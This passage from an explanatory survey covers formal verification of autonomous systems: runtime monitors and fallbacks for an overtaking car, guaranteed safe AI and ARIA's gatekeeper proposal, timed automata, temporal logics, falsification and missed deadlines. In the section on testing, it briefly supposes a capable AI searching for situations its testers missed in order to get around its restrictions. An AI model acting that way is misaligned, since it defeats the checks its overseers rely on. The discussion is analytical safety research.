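It also depends on the sensors. If each position is wrong by up to 10 centimetres, B's speed measured over a tenth of a second can be wrong by up to 2 metres per second, which hides the difference between 15 and 15.3. With a radar that measures speed to within 0.1 metres per second, the monitor could raise the alarm at a measured speed above 15.2. If B accelerated at 1 metre per second squared, the alarm would come within about 0.4 seconds. The 2018 paper extends ModelPlex to imperfect measurements.

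Some errors go undetected even with precise speeds. If the camera consistently places C 40 metres too far away, every change in C's position still fits the model and every check passes, even though J was false when A pulled out. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states more generally that a monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical and neural states into the quantities the monitor reads. The paper also warns that engineers can't directly monitor every property they can prove. For example, no finite recording can show that A will never "eventually" move back.

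The monitor wouldn't warn of the tractor in the earlier example either, because the positions of the three cars keep satisfying the conditions. The conditions would first be violated on impact, when A is no longer moving at 25 metres per second.

### When the monitor raises an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the car can still do something safe. In the Simplex design from the 1990s, a complex controller normally drives, and a simple verified controller takes over when a monitor's check fails. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares Simplex with ModelPlex, whose monitors can trigger the same kind of switch but come with a proof and check the physical motion as well as the controller's commands.

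Recovery depends on whether the violation is a bad command or unexpected motion. If A's planner issues a command that the model forbids, the car can discard it before it reaches the steering or brakes and use the fallback controller's command instead. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* calls such a violation recoverable because it has had no permanent physical effect. But A can't undo B's acceleration, so the fallback controller has to start from wherever the cars are by then.

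Suppose the fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared and return to the left lane behind B. If B's driver starts to accelerate one second after A pulls out, A is still 20 metres behind B, so it can pull in at once. It needs only 10 metres to match B's speed, even if B immediately stops accelerating. Two seconds later, the same fallback would be fatal because A would be level with B and 110 metres from C. A would need at least four seconds to fall behind B again, but C would reach it in about two and a half.

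A could instead accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. Even if B accelerates at 1, A is 20 metres ahead after 1.7 seconds, and A and C have closed about 90 of the 110 metres between them. So the verified fallback can't always be the same action. Engineers have to work out which action is safe in each state, prove that it is safe, and make sure the monitor switches while one of those actions is still available.

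The fallback's proof also relies on assumptions, and the event that triggers the alarm may have made them false. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects when a car's brakes no longer slow it down as quickly as they should. The monitor cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop driving or drive only in less hazardous conditions. In the overtaking example, if A's brakes could slow it by only 2 metres per second squared, A would need 25 metres to match B's speed, so it would hit B if it started braking 20 metres behind.

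Fisher objects to the common practice of building an autonomous system, letting it act without restriction and relying on a monitor to flag anything bad. The numbers above support his objection, because an alarm after three seconds beside B would be useless if it could only trigger braking. The objection is weaker if engineers have verified the monitor and the fallback together, and the fallback has a safe action for every state in which the alarm can occur.

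In the interview with Creighton, Platzer imagines a more flexible response. A car following another driver does not know whether that driver is looking for a parking space, in a hurry or about to change lanes, so it keeps several models and switches between them as they become more or less likely. Switching to the most likely model can still be fatal if an unlikely one is true. The car could choose only actions that are safe under all the models, but it would then overtake less often, and the tractor might still be missing from every model.

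### Unfamiliar images and permitted roads

Out-of-distribution detectors, which flag unfamiliar inputs, are meant to catch things that nobody modelled. A common type compares a neural network's internal values for a new image with those for its training images and raises an alarm if they are far apart. It could flag a kind of weather that was missing from the training images, so that the car stops relying on the camera's measured error rate.

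However, familiar images can show dangerous situations. The training data may contain thousands of tractors, so a tractor in the road would look normal to the detector even though the model used in the overtaking proof doesn't include one. False alarms are also a problem. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, a detector that wrongly flags one familiar image in 1,000 will raise almost two false alarms a minute.

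According to Leahy and colleagues, neither runtime monitoring nor out-of-distribution detection aims to identify when a model no longer reflects the system or its surroundings. This understates what ModelPlex does, since it compares each measured change with the model, but their claim holds for anything the model has no variable for.

Engineers can also restrict the conditions in which the car may rely on its proof. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as the type of road, the weather and the time of day. For overtaking, it might include only straight two-lane roads in clear weather, with no junctions or field entrances for 500 metres. This excludes the tractor if the map is correct and nobody has cut a new entrance through the hedge.

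But conditions can change halfway through a manoeuvre. If fog comes down while A is beside B, A has left its domain but can't simply switch itself off. A also can't check some assumptions in advance, such as whether B's driver will speed up.

Leahy and colleagues want systems to distinguish between being outside their permitted conditions and having a wrong description of those conditions. A thermometer can show that the road is colder than the domain allows, but not that the tyres grip less well at permitted temperatures than the model predicts. They also note that roads are fairly structured, and that a home robot would need a different way of describing its domain.

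### Updating the safety argument in service

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Makers usually assemble it before the system goes into service. A dynamic assurance case records which claims depend on which evidence and changes when the evidence does.

Suppose the proof that overtaking is safe relies on the camera missing at most one oncoming car in 100. In service, it misses 9 out of 400. If the true rate were one in 100, the camera would miss 9 or more out of 400 only about 2 per cent of the time. The system could withdraw the claim about the camera, mark the proof as unsupported and stop the car from overtaking until engineers have investigated.

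This works only if something else, such as the radar, reveals the cars that the camera missed. If both sensors miss them in fog, the recorded miss rate stays low and the safety argument looks stronger than it is. The car will also have overtaken many times before enough misses accumulate.

The car may also change. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, point out that makers can now modify critical software over the air, contrary to standard engineering practice. A dynamic assurance case can show which proofs and tests relied on the old version, but somebody still has to replace them. Leahy and colleagues consider a system that replaces them itself, for example by running new simulations, but note that engineers would then have to verify the verification program.

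### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want proofs to cover far more of the physical world than an overtaking car. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

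These are the ingredients of the claim S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, with the world model as E. The ambition is new, because the world model is supposed to handle uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. One proposed application is to show that a requested DNA sequence carries no more than a specified risk of harm. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) went further and described DNA synthesis machines and drones that would not operate without a proof of safety.

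The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* argues that ordinary testing will not be reliable enough to certify powerful AI systems, because they might exploit situations beyond human experience. The agency also expects people will eventually be able to build models that comprehensively capture the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends.

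The programme has changed considerably since it began in 2024, when the plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI agents and let them act only within proven limits. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the part of the programme that would have spent £18 million on machine learning because commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the required skills would soon be developed without public money.

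ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports a second cut, in which the agency dropped its planned call for further cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus. Existing projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple became an adviser, and in May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now focuses on tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs, and it ends in late 2027.

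Cyber-physical systems remain among the longer-term targets of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme. Ammann describes a possible version of the Simplex design, with a main controller, a runtime monitor, a backup controller and a proof about all three together. For now, the programme invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team then attacks the software.

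### Can a world model be good enough?

The basic objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof applies to a symbolic description of the world, not to the world itself. For example, NASA engineers formally analysed the design of the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but nobody had a proof that the rover would land safely. The objection refutes any claim to have proved something about the world without assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid it because their proofs are explicitly relative to a world model. The main disagreement is over whether anyone can build a world model trustworthy enough for safety guarantees to depend on it.

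Sceptics doubt that physical systems can be modelled accurately, because the systems are so complicated. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms, which was a leading result at the time. A human body has trillions of cells, and a new virus may take years to do its damage. Collecting the starting data would also be an enormous task. Mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

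The comparison is too demanding for some problems, because a proof can use a safe bound instead of an exact simulation. The overtaking proof needs only a limit on C's speed, not a simulation of the driver's brain, and engineers can choose a limit higher than any car could reach on that road. But nobody has a comparably simple bound on what an unfamiliar DNA sequence can do in a human body, so the objection is strong for biology and weaker for braking distances.

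Supporters reply that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Critics answer that engineers can't calculate most everyday behaviour from those laws and instead use approximations that hold only in particular conditions. Even perfect laws wouldn't guarantee that the model for a car is right, because engineers can still leave out objects that obey those laws, as they did with the tractor.

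A more persuasive reply is that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, rather than trying to verify existing ones. They can begin with the software and hardware that protect power grids and communications. Ammann cites evidence for this from HACMS, a project by the US defence research agency DARPA. Software components with proofs, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, one of which was a manned helicopter. This shows that proofs can make a physical machine harder to hack, but it doesn't show that the helicopter can't crash.

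Digital systems are easier to model because much of their environment is also software, with rules that people wrote down. Engineers can try to prove that a program does what its specification requires. But to prove that it will never harm any other computer on the internet, they would need a model of all those computers, including their undiscovered faults.

Supporters also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and events have supported this. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped to prove security properties of a messaging system. Sceptics had always seen accurate world models as the main difficulty. They argued that AI would help with proofs long before it could supply such models, and that an AI able to supply them might already be dangerous. Ammann agrees with the sceptics about where the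 main difficulty lies. She writes that as proof search grows, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

Even if anyone can check a proof, they may not be able to check that it describes the machine they are using. A regulator may confirm that every step is valid without knowing whether the DNA machine on the table has the wiring described in the proof, and a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer at all. Ammann lists this as an open problem and points to work on supply-chain security and confidential computing. Such work could connect a proof to a particular machine, but only by adding inspections, trusted hardware or both.

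### Is simulation the only realistic alternative?

Sifakis and Harel conclude that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate an autonomous system as a whole. Sifakis had already argued that engineers cannot predict every danger on an open road. He and Harel add that engineers lack adequate ways to model large groups of vehicles whose members and interactions keep changing.

Simulation has an advantage over proof because engineers can simulate a camera network with 100 million parameters just by running it, whereas current tools can prove very little about it. Engineers can also include rain, cyclists and impatient drivers in the same test without finding a formula that covers every combination.

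But if nobody has programmed B's driver to accelerate, A will pass a million simulated overtaking tests without meeting a driver who accelerates. Sifakis and Harel acknowledge that existing test methods depend on models, and that autonomous systems will need far more powerful modelling as well as proper criteria for success.

Unlike proofs and simulations, tests on real roads can reveal things that nobody thought to model. But they are slow, as the figure of three million accident-free hours showed, and the results apply only to the roads used in the tests.

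ARIA's argument that testing is too unreliable is strongest for an AI system that searches for ways around its restrictions. Drivers on a country road don't usually look for the one situation that a car's testers missed, but a capable AI might. It could also find the situation in which the world model is wrong. The argument is a reason not to rely on tests, but it supports proofs only where the world model errs on the safe side.

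Most of the practical recommendations are compatible. Fisher recommends that engineers prove properties of the decision-making software, simulate or monitor the control components, and test the whole system in practice. Sifakis and Harel favour designs that combine models with machine learning, and they discuss the growing reliance on safeguards that act while the system runs. Ammann includes monitors that check whether observations fit the world model. A car maker could prove the overtaking rule, derive a monitor from the proof and then drive the car for a long time without contradicting any of these positions.

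ARIA disagrees with Sifakis and Harel about what would justify deploying a powerful system. ARIA holds that testing cannot be enough and that comprehensive world models will eventually be possible, while Sifakis and Harel see no realistic way to validate a whole system except by testing it. The cyber-physical projects that ARIA planned would have provided some evidence about world models. ARIA said it cancelled them because of the speed of AI progress, and it reported no failed proof, so the cancellation is not evidence against such models. However, because of the cancellation, the programme's remaining work will mostly test proofs about software.

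## Time: deadlines, sampling and late computations

Even a model that describes the road and the other drivers correctly can be wrong about timing. In the overtaking example, a command that arrives 0.3 seconds late could cause a crash. The automated car A and the oncoming car C approach each other at up to 50 metres per second with 10 metres to spare, so A must move back to the left less than 0.2 seconds after it gets 20 metres ahead of the slower car B.

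### Clocks and regions

Alur and Dill (1994) introduced the standard model for such problems in *A Theory of Timed Automata*. A timed automaton has a finite number of locations and a finite number of clocks, which all run at the same speed. A transition between locations can reset clocks to zero, and it can have a condition that compares a clock with a whole number. A location can also limit how long the automaton may stay there.

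Suppose A measures all positions every 100 milliseconds and then takes 20 to 80 milliseconds to decide whether to move back. The automaton needs a clock s for the time since the last measurement and a clock r for the time since A got 20 metres ahead of B. Its main transitions are:

- from "passing" to "waiting" when A gets 20 metres ahead, whatever the value of s, with r reset to 0;
- from "waiting" to "deciding" when s reaches 100, with s reset to 0;
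- from "deciding" to "moved back" when s is between 20 and 80.

The property to verify is that r never reaches 200 before A has moved back. In the worst case, A gets 20 metres ahead just after a measurement, waits almost 100 milliseconds for the next one and then takes 80 milliseconds to decide, so the delay is less than 180 milliseconds. A and C cover at most 259 of their 260 metres in that time, so A is safe by one metre.

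A program that checks this automatically has to deal with infinitely many clock values. Alur and Dill's solution was to group them into regions. Two sets of clock values belong to the same region if they agree on three points:

1. Each clock has the same whole-number part in both, or is above the largest number in its conditions in both.
2. The same clocks are exactly at a whole number.
3. The fractional parts of the clocks are in the same order.

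The third point determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. If s is 1.3 and r is 0.6, r will reach 1 before s reaches 2. The same is true if s is 1.2 and r is 0.9, so both pairs of values are in the same region. If s is 1.6 and r is 0.3, s reaches 2 before r reaches 1, and a different transition may become possible. Within a region, the automaton can always take the same transitions in the same order, so the program needs to check only one representative of each region.

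For n clocks, where cᵢ is the largest number that the automaton compares with clock i, the number of regions is at most

n! · 2ⁿ · (2c₁ + 2) · (2c₂ + 2) · … · (2cₙ + 2).

Each factor 2c + 2 counts the possible positions of one clock: the c + 1 whole numbers from 0 to c, the c gaps between them, and everything above c. The factor n! counts the possible orders of the fractional parts, and 2ⁿ allows for ties. The bound overestimates the number of regions. For a single clock with c = 2, it gives 12 instead of six.

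Three clocks with a largest number of 10 have up to 511,104 regions, which a computer can handle easily. Ten such clocks have up to about 10²³. The bound also depends on the units. If the largest number stands for ten seconds and engineers switch to units of 10 milliseconds, that number becomes 1,000, and the bound for three clocks rises to 385 billion.

Alur and Dill proved that the memory needed to check a timed automaton grows only polynomially with its size, because the checking program does not have to store all the regions at once. The running time can still grow exponentially. They also proved that no program can decide for every pair of timed automata whether the second allows everything the first can do. Engineers therefore can't always check a system by writing its specification as a second automaton and comparing the two.

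According to the handbook chapter *Model Checking Real-Time Systems*, regions are too fine-grained for practical use, so tools work with zones instead. A zone is a set of clock values described by limits on the clocks and on the differences between them. All possible clock values in the location "waiting" form the single zone 0 ≤ r ≤ s ≤ 100, which covers 30,301 regions. A tool can store any zone for two clocks as a table of nine numbers, however large the limits are.

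Zones don't prevent state explosion when there are many components, each with its own clock. One remedy is to infer conditions that always hold for each component and combine them, as in *Compositional Verification for Timed Systems Based on Automatic Invariant Generation* (2015). The paper reports that this took 0.5 seconds for a railway gate controller with 50 trains and 73 minutes for one with 500. That is almost 9,000 times as long for ten times as many trains, but still far better than exponential growth.

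### Deadlines in temporal logic

Vehicle requirements include many kinds of deadline. In *Formal Specification & Analysis of Autonomous Systems in PrCCSL/Simulink Design Verifier* (2018), an autonomous vehicle's controller receives five inputs: speed, road sign type, direction, gear and torque. All five must arrive within 40 milliseconds of each other. At 25 metres per second, a car travels a metre in that time, so inputs that arrived much further apart would describe different places on the road. Other requirements set a minimum delay, such as half a second between detecting an obstacle and accelerating again.

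Metric temporal logic (MTL) can express such requirements by adding time limits to the operators G and F. F_[0,2] p is true at a given moment if p is true at some point in the next two seconds, and G_[0,2] p is true if p stays true throughout them. The formula for "as soon as you can", which had no deadline, becomes

G (A is in the right-hand lane and x_A − x_B ≥ 20 → F_[0,2] (A is in the left-hand lane)).

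When time is continuous, no program can decide for every MTL formula whether a given timed automaton satisfies it. *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010), a survey, links this to constraints that require an exact time, such as "exactly one second later".

Exact timing constraints can make satisfiability undecidable because they allow a formula to copy information without error. A formula can require every event to have a copy exactly one second later and forbid any other events. One second of continuous time can contain any number of events, so those events can represent a computer's entire memory. With a few changes, the formula can require each second to represent the memory from the previous second after one more computation step. A program that could decide whether such formulas are satisfiable would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If a copy may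 come anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds later, copies can appear in a different order from the original events, or several events can share one copy, so the information is lost.

Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is MTL without exact times. It is decidable over continuous time, but the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *On the Timed Temporal Logic Planning of Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2017) calls this "fairly low" for timed systems, which shows how hard the other problems in this area are. *Generalizing Non-Punctuality for Timed Temporal Logic with Freeze Quantifiers* (Krishna, Madnani and colleagues, 2021) presents a more expressive logic with the same exponential memory requirement. Its formulas can store the time of one event and compare it with the times of later events, as long as they obey a restriction similar to MITL's.

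Even the basic result for MITL needed correction. Decision procedures translate a formula into a timed automaton, but *Revisiting MITL to Fix Decision Procedures* (2019) found that the automaton was not always equivalent to the formula. The paper provides a new translation and describes a fragment of MITL that needs only polynomial memory to decide. In this fragment, which includes the overtaking formula, every time interval either starts at zero or has no upper bound.

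Exact times are less of an obstacle to decidability in finite records of separate events. If the operators look only forward, a formula can require every event to have a copy but cannot rule out extra events, so the copied memory can contain errors. *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* shows that MTL is decidable in this setting, although the running time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. *Partially Punctual Metric Temporal Logic is Decidable* (2014) shows that the logic remains decidable when backward-looking operators are added, provided that exact times appear in operators of only one direction.

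Giving up exact times matters little for a car, because nobody needs A to move back exactly two seconds after passing B, and no sensor could confirm that it had. The difference between continuous time and a record of separate events matters more. If a formula applies only to recorded moments, A can crash between two of them and still satisfy "no crash".

### Measuring the margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same timed operators to inequalities over quantities such as distances and speeds. A common type of requirement, which *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* calls reach-avoid, combines a deadline for reaching a target with a condition that must hold along the way. For example, car A should be ahead of B within 30 seconds and should not hit anything during that time. If A never overtakes B, it violates the requirement.

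An STL formula also has a robustness value, a number that measures by what margin a signal satisfies or violates it. The value at time t follows from a few rules:

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| signal ≥ c | the signal at time t, minus c |
| not φ | the value of φ with the opposite sign |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| G_[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
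| F_[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ between t + a and t + b |

A positive value means the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value means the signal violates it. If the value is zero, the signal may either satisfy or violate the formula.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 10 metres from a mast. It measures the distance every 0.1 seconds and gets 11.2, 10.4, 10.4 and 11.2 metres. The margins are 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2 metres, so the robustness value of "always at least 10 metres" is the smallest margin, 0.4. The drone would still meet the requirement at these four times if each measurement were up to 0.3 metres too high.

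The value is in the units of the signal, so it doesn't measure how late A is. If A is still 0.3 metres short of the left-hand lane when its two seconds are up, the value is −0.3, whether A reaches the lane a tenth of a second later or never. Formulas that combine metres with metres per second also need a common scale, because otherwise the choice of units can change which of two values is smaller.

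Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, whose logic for probability distributions appeared earlier, use robustness values between −1 and 1 to compare two systems. They prove that if one system satisfies a formula with a robustness value greater than its distance from the second system, the second system satisfies the formula too. An engineer could use this to apply a result from a simulator to a real machine, but would first need a reliable bound on the distance between them.

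### Between the samples

The drone's four measurements don't prove that the gap was always at least 10 metres. If the gap can change by up to 10 metres per second, it may have shrunk for 0.05 seconds after the second measurement and then grown again. It would have been only 9.9 metres halfway between the two middle measurements. In general, if two measurements a and b are Δ seconds apart and the signal changes by at most L per second, its lowest possible value between them is

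(a + b − L · Δ) / 2.

The robustness value of the samples must therefore exceed L · Δ / 2 to guarantee that the formula holds at every moment. Here this threshold is 0.5, so a value of 0.4 is not enough. If the drone measured the gap every 0.05 seconds and the lowest measurement were still 10.4 metres, the threshold would fall to 0.25 and the proof would succeed.

Knowing more about the motion also helps. To reach 9.9 metres, the gap would have to switch instantly from shrinking at 10 metres per second to growing at 10 metres per second. If the gap's rate of change can vary by no more than 100 metres per second each second, the gap can dip by at most 12.5 centimetres between the two middle measurements. It then never falls below 10.27 metres, so the original four measurements are enough.

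Sampling misses larger movements on the road. A and C can come 5 metres closer within 0.1 seconds, half of the 10 metres they have to spare. Simulations have the same weakness, since they also calculate positions at separate moments. The model of Castiglioni and colleagues also moves in steps, each of which combines the effects of the software with those of surroundings that change continuously between two ticks of the computer's clock.

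Recorded measurements can also be inaccurate, missing or wrongly time-stamped. In *Design and Verification of Autonomous Systems in the Presence of Uncertainties*, Ghosh (2023) develops methods for monitoring such records and tests them on models of anaesthesia, adaptive cruise control and an orbiting aircraft. Another method takes measurements only when necessary. The drone could do the same. If the gap is 14 metres and can shrink by at most 10 metres per second, it will be at least 10 metres for the next 0.4 seconds, so the drone can skip three measurements.

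### Searching for a failure

Robustness values can guide falsification, a search for failures. A program simulates the system with some input, calculates the robustness value, and changes the input to try to lower the value in the next simulation. If the value becomes negative, the program has found a counterexample.

In the overtaking example, the input might be B's acceleration while A is passing, and the value might be the distance left between A and C when A moves back. If B doesn't accelerate, 10 metres are left. If B accelerates at 0.1 metres per second squared, 3.4 metres are left. An ordinary test would report "no crash" both times, but the program can use the drop in the value to choose a higher acceleration next. At 0.2 metres per second squared, the value is −3.9, which means that A and C needed 3.9 metres more than they had, so the program has found a crash in its third simulation.

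A realistic search is harder because B's acceleration can vary from moment to moment. If the acceleration is set once per second for ten seconds, the program has to search in ten dimensions. It can get stuck at an input where every small change raises the value, even though a very different input would cause a crash. And if a crash happens only when a warning light comes on, and the value doesn't change until then, the program has to find the right input by luck.

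Falsification needs only a simulator, so it works for large neural networks and for industrial software that nobody has modelled mathematically. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* cites a set of benchmarks from 2020 that includes modified safety specifications from Volvo Cars. However long the search runs, failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the system meets its specification.

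### Verdicts before the end

A runtime monitor for STL has to work with an unfinished signal. It can't report that A has broken its two-second deadline until the two seconds are over, and it can never confirm a property that must hold forever. A conservative monitor therefore calculates a range for the final robustness value. After the drone's first two measurements, 11.2 and 10.4 metres, the final value can be at most 0.4. The gap could shrink to as little as 8.4 metres in the remaining 0.2 seconds, so the final value lies between −1.6 and 0.4.

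This range is often too wide to be useful. A monitor can narrow it by predicting how the signal will continue, but then it must allow for prediction errors. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) bounds these errors using the method described earlier for bounding a camera's error. If recorded flights show that the predicted robustness value is at most 0.3 too high with 95 per cent probability, a prediction of 0.5 means the true value is at least 0.2 with the same probability.

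As with the camera, the new flight has to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. It may not be if the drone changes course when warned, because it got no warnings in the recorded flights.

### When the computer finishes late

Most controllers measure, calculate and send a command, repeating these steps at a fixed rate. The calculation has to finish before the next measurement. Engineers traditionally found an upper limit for its running time and then proved that every calculation would meet its deadline, even when several programs shared the processor.

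Designing for the slowest case has become impractical for autonomous cars. According to Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, running times on modern hardware often have a long tail, meaning most calculations are quick but a few take far longer. Memory caches and other programs on the same chip contribute to this variation, as do neural networks that process camera, radar or laser data, because their processing time can depend on what is in the scene. A limit that covers the slowest case is hard to find and usually very pessimistic, and a car designed around it would need an expensive computer that is idle most of the time. In industry, engineers often add a margin, such as 50 per cent of processor capacity, without formally analysing whether it is enough.

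Variation in the delay between measurement and command, called jitter, is a problem even when every calculation meets its deadline. Engineers can remove it by holding each command until the end of the period, which makes the delay constant. In the overtaking example, A would then act 100 milliseconds after each measurement instead of 20 to 80. The total delay could approach 200 milliseconds, leaving A no safety margin.

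Tests can easily overlook late calculations. If one calculation in 1,000 is late, 100 tests have a 90 per cent chance of finding no late calculations. *Oracles for testing software timeliness with uncertainty* proposes running each test many times and comparing how often each outcome occurs with the probabilities a model predicts.

How dangerous a missed deadline is depends on when it happens. A late calculation hardly matters while A is following B at a steady speed. But if A misses the deadline for the first calculation after it gets 20 metres ahead, it has to wait for the next one. The delay can then reach 280 milliseconds, in which case A and C need 264 metres and crash.

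Specialists therefore describe which patterns of missed deadlines can occur. A weakly-hard constraint might require a controller to meet at least 8 of any 10 consecutive deadlines, or never to miss more than 3 in a row. A finite automaton with four states can represent the second constraint by counting consecutive misses.

The consequences also depend on what the car does after a missed deadline. It can hold the previous command or set the command to zero, and it can abort the late calculation or let it finish and skip the next one. Suppose a car is one metre to the right of its path and steers to correct half of the error in each period. After the first period, the error is half a metre. If the car then misses three deadlines in a row and holds its last command, it moves half a metre to the left each time and ends up one metre to the left of its path. If it sets the command to zero, it stays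 half a metre to the right. However, a steering command of zero could take the car off the road in a bend.

### How far a late controller can stray

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing of Controller Implementations Under Timing Uncertainties*, Ghosh, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) use the example of a robot that must avoid obstacles while one processor runs its perception, its heat control and the program that keeps it on its path. They calculate how far the robot can stray from the path it would take if it met every deadline. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous System Controllers Under Timing Uncertainties*, a longer paper by the same group, extends the method from a single starting state to a set of starting states.

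Distance from the ideal path is a better measure for this purpose than stability, the traditional concern of control engineers. A stable car eventually returns to its path, but it may hit something first. The paper illustrates this with an F1Tenth car, a model racing car used in research. In one of 100 simulated runs with missed deadlines, the car briefly leaves the safe zone about four metres from the start.

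The exact maximum is out of reach for long runs. In 150 control periods there are 2¹⁵⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵, patterns of met and missed deadlines. Allowing no more than three misses in a row still leaves about 6 × 10⁴². Ghosh and colleagues estimate a bound from random patterns instead:

1. The program simulates 50 random patterns and takes the largest deviation, plus 0.001, as its first guess.
2. It simulates K new random patterns. If all of them stay within the guess, it accepts the guess as the bound.
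3. If a pattern exceeds the guess, the program raises the guess to that pattern's deviation plus 0.001 and returns to the second step.

The number K depends on two choices by the user: the share c of patterns that the bound should cover, and the permitted probability α that it covers fewer. Let θ be the true share. Before the test, the method treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After K successes and no failure, the probability that θ is below c is

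∫₀ᶜ θᴷ dθ / ∫₀¹ θᴷ dθ = cᴷ⁺¹.

For c = 0.99 and α = 0.00000239, K is 1,288. K does not depend on the length of the run or the number of possible patterns.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on four systems: an electrical circuit, an electric steering system, an unstable system with two variables, and the F1Tenth car. They allowed up to three misses in a row, but only one for the unstable system. For comparison, they computed proven bounds from reachable sets, with a one-hour limit. Some of the results are below, with deviations in each model's own units.

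| System and rule after a miss | Bound from random patterns | Time | Proved bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, hold and kill | 2.28 | 1.7 s | 2.28 | 0.9 s |
| Steering, hold and kill | 4.57 | 1.7 s | 4.80 | 1.6 s |
| Steering, hold and skip | 4.57 | 1.8 s | 8.88 | 178 s |
| Unstable system, zero and kill | 14.97 | 2.5 s | none | over 1 h |
| F1Tenth car, hold and kill | 10.42 | 1.8 s | 10.43 | 171 s |
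| F1Tenth car, hold and skip | 18.53 | 3.1 s | none | over 1 h |

The speed is impressive, but a proved bound covers every pattern, whereas the other kind covers at least 99 per cent of them. For the steering system with the "hold and skip" rule, the true maximum could be between about 4.57 and 8.88. If each run of 150 periods lasted 15 seconds, a car that exceeded its bound in one run out of 100 would do so every 25 minutes on average.

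The 99 per cent figure is also based on the assumption that all permitted patterns are equally likely. In real traffic, missed deadlines probably come in clusters, because a crowded scene that slows down one calculation is still there for the next. Engineers could instead sample from recorded patterns, since the method works with any distribution a program can sample from, but the recordings would need to include crowded scenes.

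Ghosh and colleagues conclude that no rule for handling misses works consistently well on all four systems, yet in their results "hold and kill" has the lowest or joint lowest bound on each. Four small systems are too few to recommend it in general, and holding the command was the worse choice in the steering example above. When they relaxed the constraint to allow one more miss in a row, they found a run for every system that exceeded the bound.

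All four models are linear and have only two variables that describe the physical system. A linear model approximates a real car, and if its paths can differ from the car's by up to δ, engineers have to add δ to the bound.

Xu and colleagues describe methods for proving bounds in reasonable time. One method tries every pattern of met and missed deadlines over a short stretch, merges the resulting states into one enclosing set for each number of consecutive misses, and repeats the process from those sets. With stretches of ten periods, a run of 150 periods requires checking at most 61,440 short patterns. The resulting bound is sound, but each merger loosens it.

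### Fast networks and accurate ones

Designers of neural networks must trade speed against accuracy, since larger networks tend to be more accurate but take longer. Suppose a small network estimates the distance to C within 5 metres in 40 milliseconds, and a large one estimates it within 2 metres in 200 milliseconds. C can come 2 metres closer to A while the small network runs, and 10 metres closer while the large one does. Unless the planner corrects for the delay, the small network's estimate is wrong by up to 7 metres when it arrives, and the large network's by up to 12. The planner's contract allows an error of at most 8 metres, so only the small network satisfies it.

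The planner can correct for part of the delay by assuming that C keeps its last known speed, but this correction requires the age of the estimate. When the running time varies from scene to scene, every estimate needs a time stamp.

Xu and colleagues also consider running the large network on a remote computer, which adds the varying delay of a radio link. Their controller combines quick estimates from a small network on board with better ones that arrive later. They judge the design by how far the set of possible states can spread over a fixed period, which reflects both delay and inaccuracy. When several networks share one computer, they give more of its capacity to the networks estimating the quantities that most affect safety.

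## Subjectivity: requirements on which people disagree

Engineers can judge whether a delay or an error is acceptable only if they know what people require of the car. The overtaking example has so far used an arbitrary distance, 20 metres, to define "do not cut in".

Suppose the automated car A moves back to the left 22 metres ahead of the slower car B, and the oncoming car C is too far away to matter. Three possible drivers of B accept minimum gaps of 15, 20 and 30 metres, so the formula G (A moves back → x_A − x_B ≥ d) has three versions, one for each value of d. A's move satisfies the versions for 15 and 20 metres and violates the one for 30.

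Two of the three drivers accept 22 metres, so it passes by majority. It also passes by average, because it is just above the average of their limits, 21.7 metres. It fails if every driver has to agree. A program can check all three rules in an instant, but someone has to choose one before the requirement can be verified.

### Why people have no single limit

A requirement can be vague even if only one person has a say in it. B's driver may be sure that 10 metres counts as cutting in and that 40 metres does not, but not know whether the limit is 21 or 22. Asking the driver more questions won't help, because there is no exact limit to find. Engineers can treat everything between 15 and 30 metres as borderline, but then they need two exact limits instead of one.

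Drivers can disagree even when each has an exact limit. Engineers may know all three limits and still not know which to use.

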